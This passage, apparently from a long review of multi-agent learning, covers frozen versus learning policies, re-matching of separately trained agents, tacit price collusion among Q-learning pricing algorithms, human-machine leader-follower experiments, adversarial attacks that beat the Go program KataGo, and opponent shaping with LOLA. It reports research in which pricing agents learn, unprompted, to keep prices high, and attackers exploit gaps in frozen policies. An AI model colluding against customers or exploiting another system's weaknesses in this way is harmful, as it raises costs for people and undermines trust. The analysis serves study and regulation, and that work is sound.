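| Both, cooperators four times faster | 0.2, 0.05 | 14.7 | 1,783 | 10 of 10 |
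| Both, cooperators four times faster | 0.05, 0.0125 | 22.6 | 1,599 | 10 of 10 |

Harmful crowding occurred even when only one population learned, and it persisted after learning stopped. Co-adaptation among the 448 cooperators may still have contributed, because they were all learning at the same time. In these one-sided runs, the partner agents had a learning rate of zero, so they never formed preferences and moved at random. A deployed frozen controller would normally follow a trained policy instead.

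The moving bands, groups of cooperators that travel around the ring together, depended largely on cooperators learning faster than defectors. After 200 episodes of training, they appeared in no run where cooperators learned at the same rate as defectors or more slowly. In longer runs at equal rates, they appeared at only 1 of 213 checkpoints. In the runs with bands, most cooperators had learned to favour the same direction, although nothing in the environment distinguishes left from right. Frozen policies could sustain the bands without further learning. When Zhang and Zhao removed the directional preference from both populations' frozen policies, the bands disappeared in 49 of 49 test runs with one pair of learning rates and in 48 of 50 with the other.

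The results here also depended on when training stopped. After 200 episodes, crowding was much milder when both populations learned at equal rates than when only cooperators learned, but the difference nearly vanished in longer runs, so the early result is weak evidence that learning defectors limit crowding. By episodes 1,400 to 1,600, clustering had reached 20.3 with equal rates and 24.9 when only cooperators learned, and welfare was lower with equal rates (1,587 against 1,731). An engineer who chose the arrangement with less crowding after 200 episodes would have ended up with lower welfare.

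A learning rate is also different from an update schedule. The slow defectors still changed their tables after every decision, but by smaller amounts, so these experiments don't cover controllers that stay fixed for months and then change a lot at once.

Unequal learning rates can also improve outcomes. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of selfish learners that play a repeated social dilemma and all update simultaneously. They end up defecting if they learn at the same rate, but cooperating if their learning rates vary enough. The shift from defection to cooperation becomes sharper as the population grows.

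## Tests that stop learning and change the partner

Most of the gridworld studies measured agents among the partners they had trained with. Another design trains many pairs separately, freezes every policy, and then tests each policy with both its old partner and one from another pair. A behaviour that continues with the old partner doesn't need further learning, but it depended on that partner if it disappears with the new one, even if each policy seemed to have learned it individually.

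Suppose buildings A and B share a feeder and have learned to take turns, with A in the preferred slot on odd days and B on even days. On another feeder, C and D have learned the same thing, with C in the preferred slot on odd days. Their engineers freeze all four policies, and each building continues to pay an average of $400 a day. If A and D then share a feeder, they still average $400. But if A and C share one, both use the preferred slot on odd days, at $500 each, and the later slot on even days, at $800 each. They average $650 a day, more than the $500 they would pay if neither had learned to take turns.

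Economists call this kind of swap re-matching. The clearest evidence comes from simulated pricing, where a policy can be small enough for researchers to inspect every entry.

### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that most of these tests use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and in every period both choose one of 15 prices at the same moment. If the prices are p1 and p2, firm 1 sells

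q1 = e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1],

and firm 2's sales have the same form. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm earns 0.22 per period if both charge the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price. If one firm stays at 1.92 while the other cuts to 1.66, the first earns 0.20 and the second earns 0.41, so this is a social dilemma like the one on the feeder.

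Each firm uses Q-learning to set its price based only on the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so a frozen policy is a list of 225 prices, one for each pair. At first the learners choose prices at random. The share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped a run once both learners' preferred prices for all 225 pairs had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

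The measure often called the collusion index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. When computed from profits, it averaged 0.85 across 1,000 runs. The learners had no way to communicate and no instruction to keep prices high.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues froze the policies and forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, and both prices usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, for example, whatever the size of the original cut. Undercutting lowered the firm's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases.

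Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, and two other results fit this. Punishment deters only a firm that cares about future profits, and the index fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the weight on the next period's profits from 0.95 to 0.35. The index was also low when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a cut.

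### Frozen policies with new partners

The forced price cuts tested each policy only against the partner it had trained with. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) used almost the same market, with 20 prices and eight levels of production cost, and trained 250 pairs at each level. The policies reached an average profit-based index between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training partners, depending on the cost level.

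The researchers then froze the policies and paired each one with a policy from a run that differed only in its random seed. On average, the new pairs played competitively over their first 1,000 periods. Prices did not recover when the frozen policies ran until they settled. In a further test, the new rival also had different production costs, and the index was 72% lower on average than in training.

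Part of the explanation is that each pair learns its own way back to the high price. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that settled on the same price but responded quite differently to the same price cut. For example, one firm in each pair might always raise its price first after a price war, and the other might follow. If re-matching then brings two followers together, each waits for the other to move and both prices stay low.

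Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the same test on a larger scale with Calvano's 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs for 2 million periods each, then switched off both learning and random choices. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, was 0.669 with the original partners, corresponding to a price of about 1.78. Across 2,000 random re-matchings, the index fell 80% to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53.

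When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138, so different target prices don't fully explain the low score. Prices also varied widely between pairs, with some at the lowest price allowed and others well above it. In 7.4% of re-matchings, the average price was below the competitive level. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, also found that two separately trained policies can earn less than they would under competitive pricing, much as A and C do on the feeder.

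These results show that prices stay high when learning stops but usually fall when the partner changes. They don't quite show that each policy adapted to one particular partner, because a policy might do badly with any unfamiliar partner, however many it had trained with. Testing this requires a comparison group of policies trained with several partners.

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained agents that either kept one partner throughout or got a random new match at the end of each episode, about every 50 periods on average. They then froze the policies of plain Q-learners and tested them against agents from separate runs. The profit-based index fell by 0.28 for agents that had kept one partner and by 0.18 for agents that had changed partners. The researchers had predicted a larger loss for agents that had kept one partner, but the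 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.26 in that direction to 0.07 in the other, so the test doesn't show whether keeping one partner made the loss worse.

An owner would face the loss either way. On a feeder, re-matching happens whenever one building's engineers install a newly trained policy, even if the other building's policy never changes. Separately trained controllers from different vendors would also be paired for the first time on their first day in service. A shared vendor could avoid this by installing both halves of a trained pair, but two copies of the same half might not work together. For example, two copies of A's policy would both take the odd days.

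### Whether the frozen policies punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question whether the learned policies punish price cuts at all. They reproduced Calvano and colleagues' results but dispute what they mean. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of them, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

When both policies are frozen, last period's prices fully determine the next prices. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually stay at one pair or repeat a cycle. This final pair or cycle is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 policy pairs (89.3%), all 225 starting points led to the same attractor. Prices in those policy pairs return to it after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that the policies recognized a price cut, punished it and then forgave it.

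Calvano and colleagues found much the same thing. In 92% of their runs, prices returned to the long-run level from every starting point, which they interpreted as the algorithms restarting their cooperation. They doubted that the return was purely mechanical because, after small cuts, both firms dropped below the forced price before recovering. That is evidence against a smooth drift back to the long-run level. But a list of 225 entries can send prices almost anywhere on the way back, so the overshoot is consistent with either a mechanical return or renewed cooperation.

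Training does make prices return to their old level more often and sooner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled Q-tables with random values, prices returned exactly to their old level in 70% of trials, taking about 14 periods. With trained pairs, prices did so in 99% of trials, taking about five periods.

The researchers also forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival responded as if the firm had cut its price, lowering its own from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. The rival's price fell below its starting level in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. There is little reason for a rule meant to deter undercutting to produce this response. The result isn't decisive, though, because a firm could in principle punish every departure from the agreed price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept.

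Another test used a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 trained policies, 77% undercut it within four periods and so lost the high prices. This is weaker evidence about punishment than it may seem, because the policies had not trained with this rival and they generally do badly against unfamiliar opponents. Their average index against nine scripted opponents was only 0.155.

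The profits from leaving the high price are more informative. If one policy is frozen, finding the best response to it becomes a single-agent problem with 225 situations, which dynamic programming can solve exactly. The best response earned on average 17.5% more in discounted profits than the learned policy. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 policies were already best responses, and only one pair had two such policies.

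This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their runs ended in a Nash equilibrium and that the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. The results probably differ because the studies considered different alternatives. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand the earlier calculation, it measures what a firm would gain by changing its price once and then returning to its learned policy, starting only from the prices the pair normally charges. Checking single changes would be enough if the check covered all 225 situations, but a check of only the usual ones can miss a plan that moves the rival into an unusual situation and keeps it there. The learners rarely visited many of those unusual situations, so the policy's responses there may be easy to exploit.

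A forced one-period price cut is therefore unprofitable for the firm that makes it, but a longer plan could be very profitable. Whether the policies "punish" depends on which deviations a punishment has to deter. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later working paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm that learners which explore at random acquire genuinely collusive strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that the scheme deters only a deviation that no optimizer would choose. Their argument is stronger on incentives, because a threat that leaves a sixth of the profits available to a careful rival doesn't explain why the rival keeps to the collusive price. A simpler explanation is that the learners stopped trying other prices before they found anything better.

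Another explanation for high prices doesn't involve threats. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe "spontaneous coupling", a statistical link that forms between the estimates of independent learners. According to Arslan and colleagues, two learners that keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices. If one tries a high price and earns well, the other also earns well in that period, whatever it was charging, so both may come to overvalue their current prices. Their own tests of this account gave mixed results, with only about half of the predictions getting even the direction right. If this account is right, these high prices require two parties that learn at the same time.

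Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only one learning method, one demand formula and one weight on future profits. They trained their main population for a fixed 2 million periods and reset the market every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained without resets until the policies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs to that stricter standard, the best response still gained 10.4% on average. This suggests that longer training removes part of the opportunity, but five pairs are too few to estimate how much. The argument about attractors also relies on a finite list of situations, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose inputs can vary continuously.

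The index also depends on how fine the price grid is. In their comparison of grids, it averaged 0.64 with 15 prices but 0.23 with 200 prices and the same amount of training. A finer grid spreads the same experience over many more situations, so each policy has less chance to learn what works.

Some learned policies may also be more robust than the averages suggest. Luo and colleagues computed the best response to individual frozen policies and found that Q-learning can produce policies that keep prices high even against an opponent playing that best response. The copying rule on the feeder has the same property.

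### Policies that ignore the rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues then restricted what the policies could observe, so that each firm's next price could depend only on its own last price. Training led to high prices only in some cost settings, mainly those with higher costs. But whatever price level a policy reached in training, it reached almost exactly the same level when it was frozen and paired with a policy it had not trained with.

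The design nearly guarantees this result. A frozen policy whose only input is its own last price produces the same sequence of prices against any rival, and only a different starting price could change that sequence. It is more surprising that such policies learned high prices at all, since they can't detect a rival's price cut and so can't punish it.

Arslan and colleagues found the same contrast in different agents. A small Q-table set these agents' prices, although each also had a language model attached. The researchers froze the agents that had always kept one partner and swapped their partners within the run. The profit-based index fell by 0.33 if the agents could see their rivals' prices but by only 0.02 if they couldn't.

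A controller that reacts to less can therefore behave more predictably with new neighbours, but it is also easier to exploit, so its earnings are not protected. A firm that charges a high price regardless of its rival is in much the same position as the user frozen at the cooperative draw in the two-user game.

Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that firms could train their algorithms separately and still end up with high prices if they all chose the same restrictions on what the algorithms observe. They conclude that regulators might then have to look at how firms design their software as well as how it behaves in the market.

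### Re-matching while learning continues

Calvano and colleagues had already paired their policies with new partners in 2020, but they left learning on. The new pairs stopped choosing prices at random and kept updating their Q-values after every period. The profit-based index first fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose as the policies adjusted to each other and settled somewhat below its original level. It could recover completely when the researchers switched random choices back on.

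The initial fall is about as large as the one between frozen policies. Using Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's average prices, the demand formula gives a profit-based index of about 0.87 if both firms charge 1.78 and about 0.22 if both charge 1.53. The two studies therefore seem to measure the same breakdown, although the comparison is rough because the prices were averaged before being converted. After the fall, a new pair that is still learning can build a new arrangement, while a frozen pair stays wherever its two policies lead.

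Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high prices return when they let the policies update. But when a policy's only input was its own last price, further updating led to lower profits than leaving it frozen. These policies already kept prices high with partners they hadn't trained with, so further learning had little to improve and could disrupt those prices.

Changing partners during training also affects prices. In Arslan and colleagues' main experiment, which ran for 8,000 periods, keeping one partner raised the profit-based index by an average of 0.27 over training, compared with random re-matching (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 comparisons. But by the end of training, the difference was clear only when the agents couldn't see their rivals' prices. When they could, it was 0.15, with an interval that included zero, so keeping one partner may mostly have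 made prices rise sooner.

In infrastructure, replacing one controller could therefore break up an established pattern without preventing a new one. The disruption may be temporary if a building's new policy and its neighbour's policy both keep learning, but if both are frozen, it lasts until somebody installs another policy.

### How long recovery would take

Luo and colleagues say recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds in the earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues. Calvano and colleagues report only that it took less than a tenth of the original learning time. Luo and colleagues put that learning time at about 1.5 million rounds, so the upper limit would be about 150,000 rounds. The calendar time depends on how often the controllers act.

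| Stage | Periods | Five-minute periods | Hourly periods | Daily periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, as Luo and colleagues report it | 40,000 | 139 days | 4.6 years | 110 years |
| Recovery, upper limit | 150,000 | 1.4 years | 17 years | 411 years |
| Original training | 1.5 million | 14 years | 171 years | About 4,100 years |

Recovery could take less than a year in a market with five-minute periods, such as Australia's electricity market, but with daily prices it would take longer than any firm's planning horizon. In a market that traded every second, 40,000 periods would take 11 hours.

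These figures apply to one slow learning method, Q-learning, which changes only one of its 3,375 stored values in each period. Calvano and colleagues chose it partly because it is simple. Methods that generalize from one price to similar prices could learn much faster. Unlike Q-learning agents, the agents in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) begin to raise prices as soon as they are allowed to. The learning rate an owner chooses after deployment also matters.

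Firms could also do much of the learning in a simulator, where 40,000 periods take seconds. This would help only if the simulated rival resembled the real one, because otherwise the policy would again face a rival it had not trained against. A firm might still save time by training against many possible rivals in the simulator and making only the final adjustments in the market.

The 40,000 periods also mark roughly the end of the recovery. Calvano and colleagues report that profits rise quite rapidly after the initial fall, so customers could be paying noticeably more well before the policies settle. Someone estimating the harm would need the whole path of prices as well as the date learning ends.

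The re-matching test left out other changes that make the real time longer. It held costs and demand constant and kept the same two firms in the market throughout. In a separate experiment, Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods, and the profit-based index fell below 0.60 even after full training. Learners in a power market would face more kinds of change than this, including changing fuel prices, new batteries and different weather every day.

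Partners also may not stay together long enough. A quarter contains about 26,000 five-minute periods, so if either owner installs a newly trained policy every quarter, the next re-matching comes before 40,000 periods have passed. Learning could then keep restarting and prices might never fully recover, although a new policy that starts from the old one would lose less.

Only hot afternoons count on the feeder. If the contested part of each afternoon lasts four hours, a quarter with thirty hot afternoons provides 1,440 relevant five-minute periods. Collecting 40,000 would take 28 such quarters, or seven years. A learner might need fewer, because choosing when to cool is simpler than choosing from a list of 225 prices, but 139 days would be the wrong starting point for the estimate because it counts every five-minute period of the day.

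### Re-matching outside pricing

The same loss appears in games that don't involve prices. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure called joint policy correlation. They repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed. They then put the players' average scores in a square table, with player 1's policies in the rows and player 2's in the columns. The diagonal holds the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of pairs whose players came from different training runs.

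The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average on the diagonal and O is the average elsewhere. A loss of zero means that training partners do no better than strangers. In one small game where the players could see almost everything, the loss was 34.2%, even though the strangers had trained with the same method in the same game.

In two other games, including a version of Gathering, Lanctot and colleagues found no such loss. They suggest those games didn't require the players to coordinate, so the policies were effectively independent. This fits the earlier matches in Gathering, where aggression appeared to be a trait of the policy. Controllers that never need to take turns or move in a particular order may also lose little when their partners change.

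Lanctot and colleagues reduced the 34.2% loss to 5.5% with a training method that prepares each agent for a mixture of other policies, so the loss in the first game came largely from how the agents had trained. An owner who expects new neighbours could use this method, but would have to train the controller against many policies it may never meet.

The 2021 benchmark *Melting Pot* tests agents alongside "background populations", groups of agents that were trained in advance and then frozen. Developers can train their own agents on the same maps, but those agents don't meet the background populations until the test. They get no further training during the test, and the score is their average return. In some tests they are the majority and a few background agents join them, while in others they join a group made up mostly of background agents.

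The benchmark had more than 80 such tests at its release, covering social dilemmas, shared resources and the division of tasks. When its designers applied them to standard learning methods, they found weaknesses that the training scores hadn't shown. For example, a group that does well by itself might fail to protect a resource from a greedy visitor, or might not fit in with residents who divide the work differently.

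A poor score on *Melting Pot* is harder to interpret than a high joint policy correlation, because the strangers may have trained with different rewards and so can differ in their objectives as well as their conventions. Joint policy correlation changes only the random seed, which isolates the effect of conventions. But an owner is more likely to face the *Melting Pot* situation, since a neighbour's controller will probably have its own objective and come from a different developer.

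Later work has looked for ways to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Arslan and colleagues summarize this research as showing that randomly pairing agents within one training group isn't enough, because the agents still overfit to that group's members. Their own results are consistent with this, since agents that had changed partners throughout training still lost 0.18 on the index when they met policies from another run. Instead of relying on random pairing, researchers have trained agents against deliberately varied pools of partners.

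## Experiments in which one side keeps learning

Re-matching tests usually freeze both policies or let both keep learning. Owners will often face a mixed case, in which one controller is frozen or slow while its rival keeps adapting. In the models of fast and slow learners, the slow side can end up leading. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested that prediction on people in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*.

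### People against a machine of adjustable speed

Twenty people each moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on their screen as short as possible. The cursor's position was the person's action h, between −1 and 1. The bar's height also depended on a machine's action m, which the person couldn't see. The person's cost and the machine's cost were

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125,

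c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm.

If the machine's action m stays fixed, the person's best action is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response is m = h. Both conditions hold at the Nash equilibrium, where each action is −0.2. But if the machine always copies h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader. It reduces the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080, while the machine's cost is 0.020 in both cases. In the two-user game, by contrast, the follower's earnings fell from 16 to 9.

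At each time step, the machine moved a fraction α of the way from its current action to h. The researchers used seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 60 steps a second, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap when α = 0.003 and about a tenth of a second when α = 0.1. Each person played every rate twice in random order, for 40 seconds each time, and the researchers sometimes mirrored the screen so that nobody could memorize the best position.

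People played close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate (α = 0) and close to the Stackelberg outcome at the fastest (α = 1). Their actions at the slowest rate differed significantly from Stackelberg (t = −26.9) but not from Nash (P = 0.20), and at the fastest rate they differed significantly from Nash (t = 21.2) but not from Stackelberg (P = 0.49). Non-significant differences don't prove equality, but the t-statistics imply average actions of about −0.18 and 0.19, with standard errors below 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.4 gap between the two predictions.

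The researchers had frozen the slowest machine at its Nash action, −0.2. The best reply to that action is also −0.2, so their choice partly determined this half of the result. If they had frozen the machine at 0.2, the best reply would have been about −0.07, which is neither equilibrium.

The machine with α = 0.003 is more informative because it moved, and Chasnov and colleagues still group its results with Nash. Forty seconds was long enough for that machine to follow, so a patient person who held the cursor at 0.2 would have seen the bar grow at first and then shrink below its old height. People seem to have judged each move by how the bar changed immediately, like the user who tried drawing 5 units and went back to 4. When the machine reacts almost instantly, that immediate change already includes its reaction.

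The follow-up study *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. It tested 30 people on each version of a similar game, some with two-dimensional actions, and found the same shift towards Stackelberg as the machine adapted faster. The researchers then replaced the single cost reading with a small map showing what positions near the cursor would cost if the machine's action stayed the same. With the map, play moved back towards Nash.

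The extra information probably did this because it left out the machine's reaction. Someone who follows such a map takes the same steps as a learner that ignores how its rival will respond. The sampling rate may also have contributed. The map version ran at 24 samples a second instead of 60, so a machine that updates once per sample would have been slower in real time at the same α. A building operator who plans against a forecast of the neighbour's load is using the same kind of map if the forecast assumes that the neighbour won't react.

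### Fast actions, slow rules

A machine can act quickly and still change its policy slowly. In two further experiments, with 20 new people in each, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a rule that immediately set its action m from the person's action h. The machine kept its rule for a whole 20-second trial and revised it after every second trial, so people had time to settle before each revision.

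To model the person, one version of the machine shifted its rule by a small constant, measured how far the person's action moved, and used the result to compute its best rule. People adapted to each new rule, and after ten rounds play had moved towards a point where each side's expectation of the other is correct. At that point, the machine's cost is about 0.043, more than twice its cost as a simple follower.

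The other version did much better with less information. It played m = Lh in one trial and used a slightly different slope in the next, then compared its own costs in the two trials and adjusted L in the direction of the lower cost. In theory, L should fall from 1 to 5/11, because a person facing that slope does best at h = 0, where the machine's cost is zero. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although its slope had not quite reached 5/11.

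| Predicted outcome | Actions (person, machine) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each expects the other correctly | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads with a rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

The machine led by changing its rule slowly and waiting for people to adapt before measuring the result. The hotel cooling system also acts much faster than it changes its policy. An owner can therefore better judge which side is likely to lead by comparing how fast the policies change than by comparing how fast each side acts, which can suggest the wrong one.

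These games lasted 10 to 14 minutes and involved one person, one machine and fixed cost functions. The results held when the researchers used cost functions of a different shape. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) pursues the opposite goal, having the machine learn to bring play to the person's best outcome, and tests this in four experiments with one- and two-dimensional actions.

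### Choosing a policy and a learning rate

In those experiments the researchers set the machine's learning speed, but firms set their own, and Luo and colleagues study what firms would choose. In their pricing game, each firm picks a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate, then plays an unfamiliar opponent for a limited number of periods. At a Nash equilibrium of these choices, no firm would gain by switching alone to another combination of policy and learning rate.

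They sort policies by two measures. *Paired cooperativeness* is the average discounted profit that two policies earn when they play each other, over all possible starting pairs of prices. *Cooperative robustness* is the same average when a policy instead faces an opponent that plays a best response to it. On the feeder, a rule that always gave way would score well on the first measure with the right partner, but badly on the second because the opponent would exploit it.

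From 1,000 Q-learning policies, Luo and colleagues drew three groups:

- "Colluding" policies were in the top third with their training partners but in the bottom third against a best response.
- "Robust colluding" policies were in the top third on both measures.
- "Less colluding" policies were in the bottom third with their partners and the middle third against a best response.

Each group could learn at a rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. The tenth option was a randomly initialized learner with a rate of 0.5. The main results cover 10,000 periods, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

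When both firms have production costs of 1, one equilibrium is for both to choose a colluding policy with the fastest rate. Neither then gains by switching, and the collusion index is about 0.70. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the firms choose at random with the probabilities below and the index is about 0.50.

| Production costs | Choices in the mixed equilibrium | Probability of the slowest rate |
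|---|---|---|
| Both firms 1 | Colluding at 0.5 (49%); robust colluding at 0.05 (28%), 0.005 (13%) and 0.5 (10%) | 13% |
| Both firms 0.8 | Robust colluding at 0.005 (53%); less colluding at 0.005 (23%); colluding at 0.5 (17%) and 0.005 (8%) | 84% |
| 1, against a rival with 0.8 | Robust colluding at 0.005 (76%); colluding at 0.005 (24%) | 100% |
| 0.8, against a rival with 1 | Less colluding at 0.005 (91%) and 0.5 (9%) | 91% |

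The best learning speed depends on the policy. A colluding policy is easy to exploit, so it needs to learn fast enough to respond when an unfamiliar opponent undercuts it. A robust policy already does well, and fast learning can make it worse.

Unequal costs remove most of the collusion. The lower-cost firm gains more from undercutting and picks a competitive policy, while the other firm protects itself with a robust one. Both policies end up close to frozen. According to Luo and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 even when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but their experiment required both firms to use the same learning settings. That requirement helped keep prices high, and it no longer applies when each firm chooses its own settings.

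Collusion also weakens when play lasts only 3,000 periods, or about a month. Firms then have less time to earn back what they lose while adapting, so the equilibria move towards robust policies. Low initial Q-values have a similar effect. If a firm initially expects little from cooperation, its current choice rarely earns less than expected, so its policy seldom changes. In the most pessimistic setting, there were so few updates that the researchers left it out of one comparison, which shows that a controller with a learning rate well above zero can behave almost as if it were frozen.

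Pairs that had trained together reached an index above 0.80 with little or no adaptation, whereas pairs that had not started lower and rose as they adapted. This result could help regulators, because two firms whose prices are high from the first day, with hardly any visible learning, may have coordinated beforehand.

The equilibria hold only among the ten available options, and firms in the model know each other's costs. None of these options is an exact best response of the kind that earned 17.5% more against frozen partners. A firm that could compute an exact best response might disrupt these equilibria, at least until its rival adapted.

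### Learning against a frozen opponent

In Go, a program that practises against a frozen copy of a much stronger opponent can learn to beat it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human on average. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) starts from an attacker that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 "visits", or steps of search, per move. The attacker had trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to defend. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs beat it.

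In a zero-sum game like Go, no opponent can gain by learning against a Nash equilibrium policy, whether or not that policy is frozen. KataGo is vulnerable because its policy has a gap, and freezing the program gave the attacker time to find it.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which used 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, the attacker won up to 92% of games. A different attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that an attacker using the ring trick beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developer added positions from the new attacks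 in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then ran this contest for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the new defender.

With a moderate amount of search, each retrained defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The defender's training data still included every previous round, so the two sides did not cycle the way the four overshooting users did.

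Yet the final attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing as the final defender, won 42% of their games even at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders used less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder but had not prevented them. A program with a different type of neural network was also vulnerable, losing 78% of its games to an adapted attacker.

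Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining the defenders against known attacks. But a periodically updated controller remains vulnerable, because each update fixes the last attack and the next one arrives while the policy is frozen again. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning, but they did not test this.

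These attackers could query KataGo's network about any position, whereas a neighbour on the feeder can only observe what the other building does on a limited number of hot afternoons. The neighbour's goal is also to keep its offices cool, and damaging the other building is not a goal in itself.

Frozen policies can fail badly even without an opponent. Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a fixed policy scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The training method was designed to rule out plain sabotage. In one failure, each agent's policy relied on the other agent moving out of the way, and both got stuck.

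### Shaping a rival that learns

The Go attackers treat their opponent's policy as fixed. If the opponent is learning, a player can also try to influence what it learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

Suppose each player's policy is a single number, θ₁ for the learner and θ₂ for its rival, and their payoffs are V₁ and V₂. An ordinary gradient learner follows the slope of V₁ with θ₂ held fixed. LOLA instead looks at the learner's payoff after the rival's next step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂ and η is the rival's learning rate. This adds one term to the slope:

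∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The middle factor is how much the learner's return depends on the rival's policy, and the last factor is how the learner's policy affects the direction in which the rival learns. The whole term is multiplied by η, so if the rival is frozen, the term is zero and LOLA becomes an ordinary gradient learner.

In the two-user game, the extra term is η times the learner's own draw, q₁. When η is 0.5, the rival moves all the way to its best response in one step and the term is q₁/2, exactly what the slow learner needed to become the leader. However, LOLA assumes a value for η, and *COLA* (2022) notes that this value may differ from the rival's true rate. The table shows where the two users settle under different assumptions.

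| Rival | η that LOLA assumes | Draws (LOLA, rival) | Earnings (LOLA, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient learner | 0 | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| Ordinary gradient learner | 0.25 | 4.8, 3.6 | 17.3, 13.0 |
| Ordinary gradient learner | 0.5 | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| Ordinary gradient learner | 0.75 | 8, 2 | 16, 4 |
| Frozen at 4 | 0.5 | 5.3, 4 | 14.2, 10.7 |
| Another LOLA learner | 0.5 | 4.8, 4.8 | 11.5, 11.5 |

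Against a frozen rival, LOLA earns less than it could if it assumes that the rival is learning. It draws 5.3 units on the assumption that the rival will cut back, which never happens, when drawing 4 would earn 16. Two LOLA learners do even worse, because each assumes that the other will cut back. *COLA* calls this behaviour "arrogant", and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same assumption about the opponent's response. Both papers propose modified updates.

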